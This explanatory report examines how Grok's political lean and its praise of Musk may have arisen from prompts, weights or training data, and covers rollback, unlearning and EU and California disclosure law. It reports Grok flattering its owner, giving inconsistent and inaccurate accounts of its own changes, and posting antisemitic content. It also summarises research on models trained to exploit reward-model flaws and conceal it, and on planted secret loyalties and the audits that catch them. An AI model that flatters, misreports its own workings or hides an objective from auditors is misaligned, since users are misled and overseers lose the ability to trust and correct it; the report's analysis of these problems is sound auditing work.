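Changing the maker's name in the prompt would be a better test. If Grok is told that another company made it and looks up that company's founder, it generally defers to owners. If it still looks up Musk, it defers to him specifically. An auditor could try this through the API, although any hidden text identifying xAI would invalidate the result.

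On 13 July Grok's prompt included a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reported. xAI was in effect admitting that the tendency lay at least partly in the weights. Two days later it announced a fix in the prompt instead. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, found the same promise of a model fix in the public prompt that November.

Web search can also introduce an owner's politics without users noticing. In the October 2026 election test, Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans with search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports a larger version of the test with search off, in which Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 43. That version also listed the candidates and their parties, so the lack of search was not the only change. But a list should make it easier to pick someone, so the lack of search is the better explanation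 for Grok's refusals.

Those figures do not establish that xAI told Grok to favour Republicans. According to Begeek, Grok usually compared both candidates and was more willing to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy. A preference for certain sources, whether xAI trained it deliberately or not, could produce that pattern, but a blunt order to pick Republicans would not.

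### The praise of Musk in November 2025

In November 2025 Grok began ranking Musk above almost everyone at almost everything. When a user asked whether it would have picked Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk as quarterback in the 1998 NFL draft, Grok chose Musk "without hesitation", according to *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025). It also called him smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, in posts that had disappeared by the time the Irish Examiner published *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*.

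Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Adversarial prompting means wording questions to draw out answers the developer did not want. Some users were certainly trying to provoke the silliest possible answers. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the questions were open-ended, and Musk's explanation doesn't account for why such prompting had suddenly started to work so well.

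Two changes at xAI were close enough in time to have caused the praise of Musk. The company had released Grok 4.1, with new weights, that week, and it had updated the prompts three days before the praise attracted attention. *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the private chatbot did not praise Musk as enthusiastically as the X bot did. As in July, this makes a cause specific to the X bot more likely, such as its instructions or the posts it reads. The new weights could still have contributed if they made Grok more sycophantic.

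Repeating the quarterback question with Jeff Bezos or Taylor Swift in Musk's place would have tested Musk's explanation. If Grok picks them too, it is choosing whichever name makes the question a joke, but if it returns to Manning, the favouritism is specific to Musk. Running both versions of the question on the previous model with the same prompt would then show whether Grok 4.1's weights mattered.

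Even a clear result would not show whether the company intended the praise. Musk called it absurd, and it embarrassed him. But a company can train a model to praise its owner and get far more praise than it wanted, or get the same result by accident after training a model that favors its owner's positions.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

When the cause lies in the weights, an auditor with enough access can estimate which training documents pushed the model towards an answer. The standard tool is the influence function, which asks how the answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more during training:

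$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

- $z$ is the training document, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $f(\theta)$ is the log probability of the answer under study, for example "the left" in reply to the question about violence.
- $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the document.
- $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.
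- $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse allows for the fact that some weights move more easily than others.

A positive result means the document made the answer more likely. For example, a model might have only two weights, where $\nabla_\theta f$ is (0.3, −0.1), $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is (−0.5, 0.2), and $H$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Multiplying the document's gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives (−0.25, 0.2), and the influence is 0.095. If the corpus held 1,000 documents, deleting this one would lower the answer's log probability by 0.095/1,000, and so its probability by about one part in ten thousand.

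Real training sets hold billions of documents, so the effect of any single one is usually tiny. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximate version of the method to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that influence was typically spread over many passages. In larger models, the most influential passages often shared the answer's ideas rather than its wording.

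The documents that state a claim may also differ from those that led a model to repeat it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced a model's factual answers to passages in a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give it. They checked this by training the model a little further on the passages each method found. An investigator who searches Grok's corpus for "left-wing violence" could therefore collect many relevant articles and still miss much of what shaped the answer.

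All this requires the weights and the training text, and xAI has published neither for current versions of Grok. The estimates are also less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting millions of documents at once, because the formula describes small changes. Retraining without the suspect text gives more reliable evidence. Waight and Yang's experiment with Chinese state media showed this in reverse, by adding text. Retraining is affordable for a small model but very expensive for one the size of Grok 4.

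A search by subject would miss some influences. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful behaviour also passed on this way, as in the GPT-4o experiment with number sequences, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations.

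The mathematics shows why the subject of the text may not matter. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change in its weights, $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a change in the weights alters the model's output on some text. The teacher's output then differs by about $J\Delta$. If the student starts from the original weights and trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its first step points along $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is:

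$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher, and usually brings it closer, whatever the text is about. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, and in the experiments the trait generally failed to pass between models that started from different ones.

Babuschkin blamed Grok's bias on text from ChatGPT, but the two models do not share starting weights, so ordinary imitation of the content is a better explanation than hidden signals. Hidden signals are a greater risk if xAI has one version of Grok write training data and then continues training from the same weights. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its own corpus could work this way.

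Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it mostly to the few tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have made different choices. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it, so a company that rewords its synthetic data may unknowingly remove hidden signals.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

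Investigators use influence estimates to study an answer that someone has already noticed. They audit for a hidden objective when they suspect that training gave the model an aim nobody outside has identified.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such audits work. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

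Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. They searched the data for odd documents, questioned the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

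Outsiders who study Grok are in the position of the fourth team. One failure is a small sample, and the team might have succeeded with better questions, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. The teams with access also knew that someone had planted an objective for them to find, an advantage that an investigator of Grok would lack even inside xAI. A political lean may have no single aim behind it, since thousands of raters who slightly prefer one kind of answer can produce a lean without intending to.

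Automated audits have had mixed results since then. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same model to an AI investigator, which found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with planted behaviours that they do not admit to when asked. Some are political, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Success in detecting the behaviours depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them. Models trained on invented documents were easier to catch than those trained on example conversations. This is worrying for Grok, because example conversations are the cheaper way for an owner to change political answers.

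### Why Grok's own explanation is not evidence

Many users asked Grok what had happened to it. Over the July 2025 weekend it told one that "no code was changed for bias", and a few days later it told others that Musk had adjusted it so it could point out patterns in Jewish surnames (both in thezvi). It called its use of the name MechaHitler "pure satire", according to Michigan Public. By the evening of 8 July, it was blaming "an earlier model iteration". After xAI's apology, it said that old code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", Engadget reports.

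The last explanation matches xAI's, but this isn't independent evidence, because Grok can read X and xAI had just posted its statement there. A language model has no record of its own training. When a user asks why it changed, it generates a plausible answer from the conversation, its search results and what it learned about chatbots in general.

The prompt is a partial exception because the model has its text and can copy it out. Users found the instruction about Musk and Trump this way, and xAI then confirmed it. A model's answers to questions about its prompt are less reliable than copies of it. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy whether its prompt contained an instruction to keep the prompt secret, it answered "Yes", but an update to *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) says that a display fault may have been hiding the text.

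Models sometimes describe their trained habits correctly. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to make risky choices without using words such as "risk" in the training examples. The model then described itself as inclined to take risks. An auditor can reasonably treat such a statement as a lead and test the behaviour. But the statement would not show who chose the training examples or why, which is what a user wants to know when asking Grok whether Musk changed it.

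### The records that would settle a case

xAI could settle most of these disputes from its own files, if it has kept them:

- The deployment log, with the time of each change and the person who approved it, would show what was new when the answers shifted.
- The complete input for a disputed reply, including hidden instructions and search results, would let investigators replay it.
- A checksum for the weights behind each product would show whether the X bot and the private chatbot ran on the same model.
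- The fine-tuning examples, rater guidelines and ratings would show what the company rewarded.
- The results of tests before release would show whether anyone had already seen the problem.

In July 2025, a congressional task force asked xAI whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). It also asked what checks xAI had introduced after promising in May that no one could change Grok's prompts without review. If those checks existed, there should be a record of who reviewed the 7 July update.

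The most useful evidence about the weekend before that update would come from rerunning the question about electing Democrats. xAI could test the June and July weights with the old and new versions of the full prompt and the old and new search results, in all eight combinations. The results would show which change altered the answer, or whether it took several together.

Showing what the company intended requires a different kind of record. A guideline instructing raters to penalise answers that cite mainstream news is good evidence that the company wanted Grok to distrust such sources. Messages from people who saw the resulting political shift in testing and released the model anyway would show that they accepted it, even if none of them had meant to cause it.

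## Undoing a change in the weights

xAI has shown how easily a company can undo a prompt edit. In July 2025 it withdrew Grok's permission to be politically incorrect and restored it a week later, The Decoder reports.

A company that regrets a change in the weights has several options, and most of them cost more or work less reliably.

| Way back | Likely cost | What the company may lose | How to tell whether it worked |
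|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old prompt | Minutes of work | Useful lines added since | Compare the text and replay saved questions |
| Redeploy an old checkpoint | Little, if the company kept a copy | Skills, knowledge and safety fixes added since | Compare checksums |
| Fine-tune in the opposite direction | Hundreds of dollars for a crude shift, far more for a careful one | Accuracy or balance on other subjects | Test many subjects, then see how easily the old lean returns |
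| Remove specific knowledge | Similar to fine-tuning | Related knowledge | Train briefly on harmless text and see whether the knowledge returns |
| Retrain from an earlier stage | Anything up to the full cost of the original training | Months of work, since all later training has to be repeated | Compare the new model with the old one on the same questions |

### Going back to a saved copy

A checkpoint of a model with 671 billion weights, the size of R1 1776, takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing it costs roughly $30 a month at ordinary cloud prices, so a company has little financial reason to delete an old version.

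In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. There is no public record of xAI doing the same to correct Grok's politics.

Rolling back a change within days loses very little, but the loss grows with every later update. Suppose xAI decided that Grok 4.3 treats liberals unfairly on abortion and went back to Grok 3. It would lose fourteen months of improvements in reasoning and coding, and any safety fixes from that time. It would also bring back Grok 3's own fault of agreeing almost completely with strongly liberal users.

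A company that plans ahead can avoid much of this loss. If it fine-tunes only a small set of added weights and keeps them in a separate file, it can remove them almost as easily as a line in a prompt. It can no longer do so as easily once it merges them into the main weights and continues training.

The company can prove with a checksum that it has restored the old weights. Outsiders need a record from before the change, such as saved answers or the first-token probabilities that researchers use to detect swapped models. If the current probabilities match the recorded ones to within ordinary noise, the old model is very probably back.

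### Training in the opposite direction

Counter-training starts from the current model, so it can keep most of what the model has learned since the change. If one owner had trained Grok to say that the left has been more violent, a later owner could fine-tune it on answers that give the actual figures. Experiments on small models suggest that this works quickly when the original change was light.

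*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples did better at first but got worse faster in the second stage. The decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The researchers call this rebound, and found it stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

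In another test, they saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although in one the two losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of text behind each behaviour. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

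$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_1\approx|\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_2$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_1|$ and $|\mathcal{D}_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and $\Delta D_1$ and $\Delta D_2$ measure how far further training moves the model away from each. OLMo 3 has about 1,350 times as much main pretraining text as example conversations, so by this formula further training would weaken the influence of the conversations about 1,350 times as much as that of the pretraining text.

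That figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. Its derivation assumes that the two datasets are independent, but OLMo's pretraining text and example conversations both lean left. If fine-tuning only strengthened a lean the model already had, the lean would probably remain when the model drifts back towards its pretraining.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect on newer models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained some models to be safe and then unsafe, and others on harmful material and then on harmless answers. Both groups quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage lasted. A few training steps removed most of the misaligned answers.

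Models that had learned safe answers from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on answers in many styles, even when the second stage of training used ordinary assistant data unrelated to safety. If Grok's owner trained it on hundreds of near-identical answers about political violence, the change might therefore fade after the next routine update. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this loss comes mainly from the training examples that conflict most with the model's current predictions.

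Some side effects of fine-tuning may come from the model drifting back toward its pretrained behavior. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned about the same probability to a harmful reply as its pretrained version did, while the ordinary assistant version assigned it a much lower probability. If this explanation is right, a company repairing a chatbot with such side effects has to restore some of its assistant training as well as correct its politics.

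A model that has returned to its earlier behaviour may still carry traces of the change. Huang and colleagues retrained models on the first dataset after the models' scores had returned close to the starting level. The longer a model had originally trained on that dataset, the faster it relearned the behaviour. Grok could therefore pass every political test after counter-training and still be unusually easy to shift back.

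To check for this, a company could briefly retrain a copy of the corrected model on the old political examples, and do the same with a model that had never seen them. If the corrected model shifts much faster than the other, the correction was shallow. Outsiders cannot run this test without the weights. The size of the effect in Grok is also unclear, since the experiments used small models and only supervised fine-tuning.

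### Removing what the model learned

When a company can identify the text that caused a problem, it can try to make the model forget it, which researchers call unlearning. Suppose xAI had trained Grok on thousands of invented documents blaming the left for most political violence. The simplest method is to run a training step in reverse:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

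In this formula, $\theta$ is the weights, $z$ is an unwanted document, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on it, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Ordinary training subtracts the last term to make the document more likely, and unlearning adds it to make the document less likely. Unlearning does not specify a replacement answer, so xAI would also have to train Grok on the answer it wanted.

Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one that never saw the documents. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training on harmless data should not teach a model that never saw the documents what they contained. The paper reports that such training often brings the content back in a model that has unlearned it. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that further training recovered some of the removed information every time. Even barely related text had this effect,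 though closely related text recovered more.

The effects of unlearning can disappear very quickly. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on the removed material to below 40% (guessing would score about 35%). One pass of training on similar but different material raised it above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. The paper's own method stayed below 40%, so the problem may be solvable, but that result comes from the method's designers.

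*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which training a model on some of the facts it had unlearned also restored others that were not in the new training data.

One likely reason is that unlearning moves the weights only a short distance. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in networks that represent logical clauses, training on unrelated clauses after an erasure moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure.

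Unlearning is better suited to removing a single implanted claim than a general political lean. A company has to specify what the model should forget, and a lean may come from millions of ordinary documents that the company wants to keep. Removing every article critical of the right would also remove much of what Grok needs to answer questions about American politics.

### Why a rewritten corpus is harder to undo

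If the rebound account is right, Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus would change what the model drifts back to. A later owner could fine-tune Grok towards the centre, but further training might then pull it back towards the rewritten text. Rewriting the corpus is more expensive than fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, but its effect would probably last longer.

*Alignment Pretraining* provides some of the best evidence that pretraining leaves lasting effects, though it concerns AI behaviour rather than politics. The study pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text about AI, then gave them identical post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios. A model pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of its text, did so in 9%.

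However, such effects do not always last. Another model in the same experiment was trained on a corpus with extra documents about badly behaved AI. It behaved somewhat worse before post-training, but better than the ordinary model afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to correct in later training. If an owner fills a corpus with slanted text, post-training could therefore weaken the slant more than the owner expects.

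Ordinary conversation may not reveal what a model retains from pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining gave almost equally well-aligned free-form answers after the same fine-tuning, but prompts designed to draw out misaligned text still produced different results. An auditor of a retrained Grok should therefore include leading questions.

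The most reliable remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the unwanted text entered the corpus. Each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, which costs roughly $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 12,000 times as many chip-hours. If the rewritten text was in the corpus from the start, xAI would have no clean checkpoint of that model and would have to start again from the original corpus, which it could do only if it had kept a copy.

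In the same study, adding the well-behaved-AI documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as including ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices in 15.2% of cases with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. The spring formula includes only the amount of text, so it doesn't account for timing. A later owner might counter much of a rewritten corpus by adding a small amount of well-chosen text at the end, although nobody has tested this on a large model's politics.

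### Who can reverse the change

xAI withdrew Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 from its API on 15 May 2026. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for either name now go to Grok 4.3 automatically, so developers' software keeps working. This is convenient for most customers but a trap for auditors. Anyone who reruns an old test on "grok-3" will still get answers, and may compare Grok 4.3 with itself without noticing.

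Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gave users of its cloud service a little longer, until 15 August, to move to another model. xAI may still have the old weights, since withdrawing a model from sale does not require deleting it, but only xAI can decide to bring them back. A developer who prefers the old answers can prompt the new model to imitate them, but the new weights limit how well that works.

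When a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can reverse a change to them. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission to retrain DeepSeek's model as R1 1776. Anyone who kept a copy of the original can also go back to it without permission, even if either company later withdraws its version. xAI has published the weights of Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, so those versions will remain available for comparison.

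Public weights also make unwanted changes easier. If a few hundred examples can undo a political slant, someone can restore it with a few hundred others, and the original developer cannot control which version people use.

### Effects that remain after a rollback

A company can restore its own model but not the models that others have trained on its answers. In this kind of training, called distillation, the student model has its own weights, which stay the same when the teacher model's weights change. If xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI later corrected a political lean in ChatGPT, Grok would keep whatever it had already learned. Every developer that had used the old answers would have to find them and retrain its model.

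Graham and colleagues had Claude write the data for their GPT-4.1 experiments, partly to avoid passing on hidden signals. Using a different family of models does not protect the student model from opinions expressed openly in the text.

Published text can also outlast the model or bad prompt that produced it. Within a day, xAI removed the prompt lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, but anyone who had already collected the posts could still train a model on them. In this respect, a prompt edit can be as hard to undo as a change in the weights.

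Grokipedia is the clearest example of Grok's text reaching other AI systems. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* reports 356,000 citations by March 2026, a figure it takes from DiResta and Robertson (2026), *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They took it from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. The original source is Law (2026), *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, which gives 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24,914,778 for Wikipedia.

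Those counts come from Ahrefs' own database of AI prompts and answers, which covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and two Google search features. The database holds only some of what these systems wrote, so the real number of citations is probably much higher. Ahrefs had also found only 737,930 Grokipedia pages, fewer than the encyclopedia had at launch. Law estimates that Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations, so Grokipedia reaches people through chatbots far more than its own readership would suggest.

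A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may have used the page only for a date, so a citation does not show that it repeated Grokipedia's slant. But errors in the source are now harder to correct. DiResta and Robertson reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had apparently not changed an article since 24 April, and that 13,002 suggested edits were waiting for a decision. They found no changes to the text of about 480 pages that had archived copies from before and after that date. Changing Grok's weights would not by itself change any of these articles.

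If xAI did correct a page, chatbots that search the web could pick up the new version almost immediately. A model trained on the old page would keep the effects of that training until its developer retrained it. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, measured how large those effects can be. They fine-tuned copies of two open Qwen models on 52,304 political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, then had simulated users argue with the models over five turns.

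| Model | Training text | How much more often it accepted left-leaning users' arguments than right-leaning users' |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 13.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Grokipedia | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Grokipedia | 0.1 points |

The larger model improved by the standard of equal treatment, because it accepted arguments from both sides about equally often. The smaller one became especially receptive to users on the radical right. Whether Grokipedia's influence counts as damage or correction therefore depends partly on the model and the standard. These models were also trained on a concentrated set of political articles, and a developer who trains on Grokipedia along with the rest of the web would probably see a much weaker effect.

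A slant may also fade as models learn from each other's text. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained models on tweets by American senators and tweets written by earlier models. The new tweets remained political but drifted towards the centre. Real training data is continually updated with new text from people and many different models, so the same slant could fade in one chatbot and persist in another.

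## What owners should publish and what the law requires

xAI published so little about its changes to Grok that outsiders had to infer most of them from the chatbot's answers. A company that retrains a chatbot for political reasons could spare outsiders much of that work by publishing a notice of a page or two. The table lists seven things the notice should contain and compares Musk's posts of June 2025 with what Perplexity published when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship.

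| What to publish | Musk, June 2025 | Perplexity, R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| The error: which answers are wrong, and on what evidence | One answer, which he called false without giving figures; "garbage" in the training data | Evasive answers on about 300 topics that China censors |
| The target: what a good answer would look like | None beyond filling gaps and removing mistakes | Direct answers on those topics, with no loss of reasoning skill |
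| The layer the company is changing | The pretraining corpus, in the post of 21 June; not stated the day before | Post-training of a named model |
| A summary of the data and the rater instructions | A request for "divisive facts"; no instructions for the rewriting | 40,000 prompts and how it found them, but not exactly where the answers came from |
| Results before and after, on a fixed test | None | More than 1,000 examples for evasion, plus reasoning benchmarks |
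| Access to the old version | No promise, though Grok 3 stayed on the API until May 2026 | Anyone can download both models |
| A named person responsible | Musk made the promise but named nobody in charge of the work | None known |

Perplexity's most serious omission is the source of the new answers, because that is where a political slant would most easily enter.

The company has to write the test before training starts, or it can pick whichever questions came out well. If it publishes the questions before training, it may train on them. It could instead publish a checksum of the question file before training and the file itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the questions didn't change.

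Naming the person who approved a change matters because xAI twice attributed a prompt edit to an employee acting without approval. That explanation is harder to use when a named person has publicly approved the change.

xAI could have published a very short notice about Grok's answer on political violence without revealing anything useful to a competitor. The company could have named the two faults in Grok's figures (their dates and scope), quoted the prompt lines it added to correct them, and attached Grok's answers to 200 questions about crime and violence from before and after the change.

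### What a published prompt reveals

The prompts xAI publishes on GitHub are among its most useful disclosures because they show the exact wording of each revision and when xAI uploaded it. Without them, the July 2025 instruction about media bias might have remained a rumour.

The published prompt files don't show everything that a given user's Grok received. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on lines it had not published. GitHub records which account uploaded a file and when, but someone else may have ordered the edit, and the product may have changed earlier or later. An auditor who sees the same prompt in June and July also can't tell from it whether the weights changed.

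xAI could close part of this gap by attaching to each reply a checksum of the standing instructions the model received, leaving out parts such as the date and the user's name. If the checksum did not match the published file, users would know that there was more text, though not what it was.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind any large chatbot, to publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so a company can't omit a political dataset because it was small or came late. It doesn't have to cover pages that a model retrieves while answering.

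The disclosure rules are broad in scope but require much less detail. For text, a company ticks one of three size ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", and it need not give the mix of sources. The Commission deliberately let companies keep exactly how they curate data confidential. If an owner added 40,000 invented documents of 500 tokens each, as in the experiments on implanting false facts, they would make up 0.0002% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

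Synthetic data has its own heading, under which a company names the models that wrote the text, but the company does not have to report using AI to "clean or enrich" data. The Commission's examples are minor additions such as image descriptions, so a page that Grok rewrote entirely should count as synthetic. However, Musk described his plan as removing falsehoods and adding missing context, and a lawyer could argue that this is cleaning and enriching.

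xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model partly on text from its own models, including Grok, "for targeted training objectives". Those words would fit algebra exercises as well as a new history of the 2020 riots. There is nothing in the document to connect the synthetic text with Musk's rewriting plan, and nothing to rule out a connection.

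xAI lists scientific text, legal documents, social media posts and source code only as examples of its sources, and it also mentions "general-interest sources", which could easily include newspapers. The absence of news organisations from the list is therefore not evidence that Musk, who has complained about legacy media, removed them.

A list of websites would have helped here. Under the template, a large company is supposed to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, but xAI gave only categories such as "community sites". This seems to fall short because the instructions call for names in the style of "example.com", though xAI could point out that the Commission also speaks of a "summarised narrative form".

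Even a full list would not show how often the model saw each site, or whether xAI had rewritten the pages first.

The deadline is also late for anyone interested in the 2025 dispute. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which would include the original Grok 4. xAI has already withdrawn that model from its API.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections to a summary, but it does not check whether a company used particular works. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the same maximum applies to a company that intentionally or negligently gives misleading answers to a formal request.

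Those requests are probably the better way to uncover a hidden political change. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can require a company to hand over its technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act requires that documentation to cover how the company curated its data and why it made its main design choices. The public would not see it, but officials might learn why xAI had rewritten a set of articles.

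So far, EU regulators seem to be focusing on issues other than political bias. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that a spokesman described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

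Mätzler also notes that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A tutor or engineer who had seen political instructions could use one, and would know far more than any summary contains. But the Act has no general ban on partisan chatbots, so if xAI's paperwork were accurate, the Office could find a deliberate shift to the right and still have no obvious breach to punish.

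### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Most of the topics are about sources, size, copyright, personal information and synthetic data. Developers also have to disclose whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why.

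Of these rules, the requirement to say why the data was processed comes closest to making a company state its motive publicly, but a company can easily answer without revealing much. xAI could write that it processed the data to improve accuracy, and Musk would presumably consider that true even if every change moved Grok in the same political direction.

A company must make a new disclosure if retraining or fine-tuning materially changes how the system functions or performs. It could argue that a chatbot that now answers questions about abortion differently still performs as well as before, so no new disclosure is needed.

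The law contains no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's attorney general to enforce it, if at all, through California's Unfair Competition Law. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff generally must have lost money or property, which would be hard to show for a slanted answer.

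xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its case has several parts:

- Its datasets are valuable because they are secret, so forcing it to disclose them amounts to taking its property without compensation.
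- The state is compelling it to speak, and should therefore have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.
- The law is too vague about how much a developer must reveal.

xAI also argues that concern about bias partly motivated the law, which would make the required disclosures politically controversial. This matters because American courts are more lenient towards rules that compel only "purely factual and non-controversial" information about a product. Sokhansanj finds the point weak, since developers don't have to report on bias at all. But California has given it some help. In its own defence, Popular AI reports, the state argues that the summaries let people judge where a system's biases might come from.

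California responds that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company with a new method for filtering data, which can disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing, and xAI has posted one as well. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

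On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied a moderately strict test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force and the constitutional questions are unresolved.

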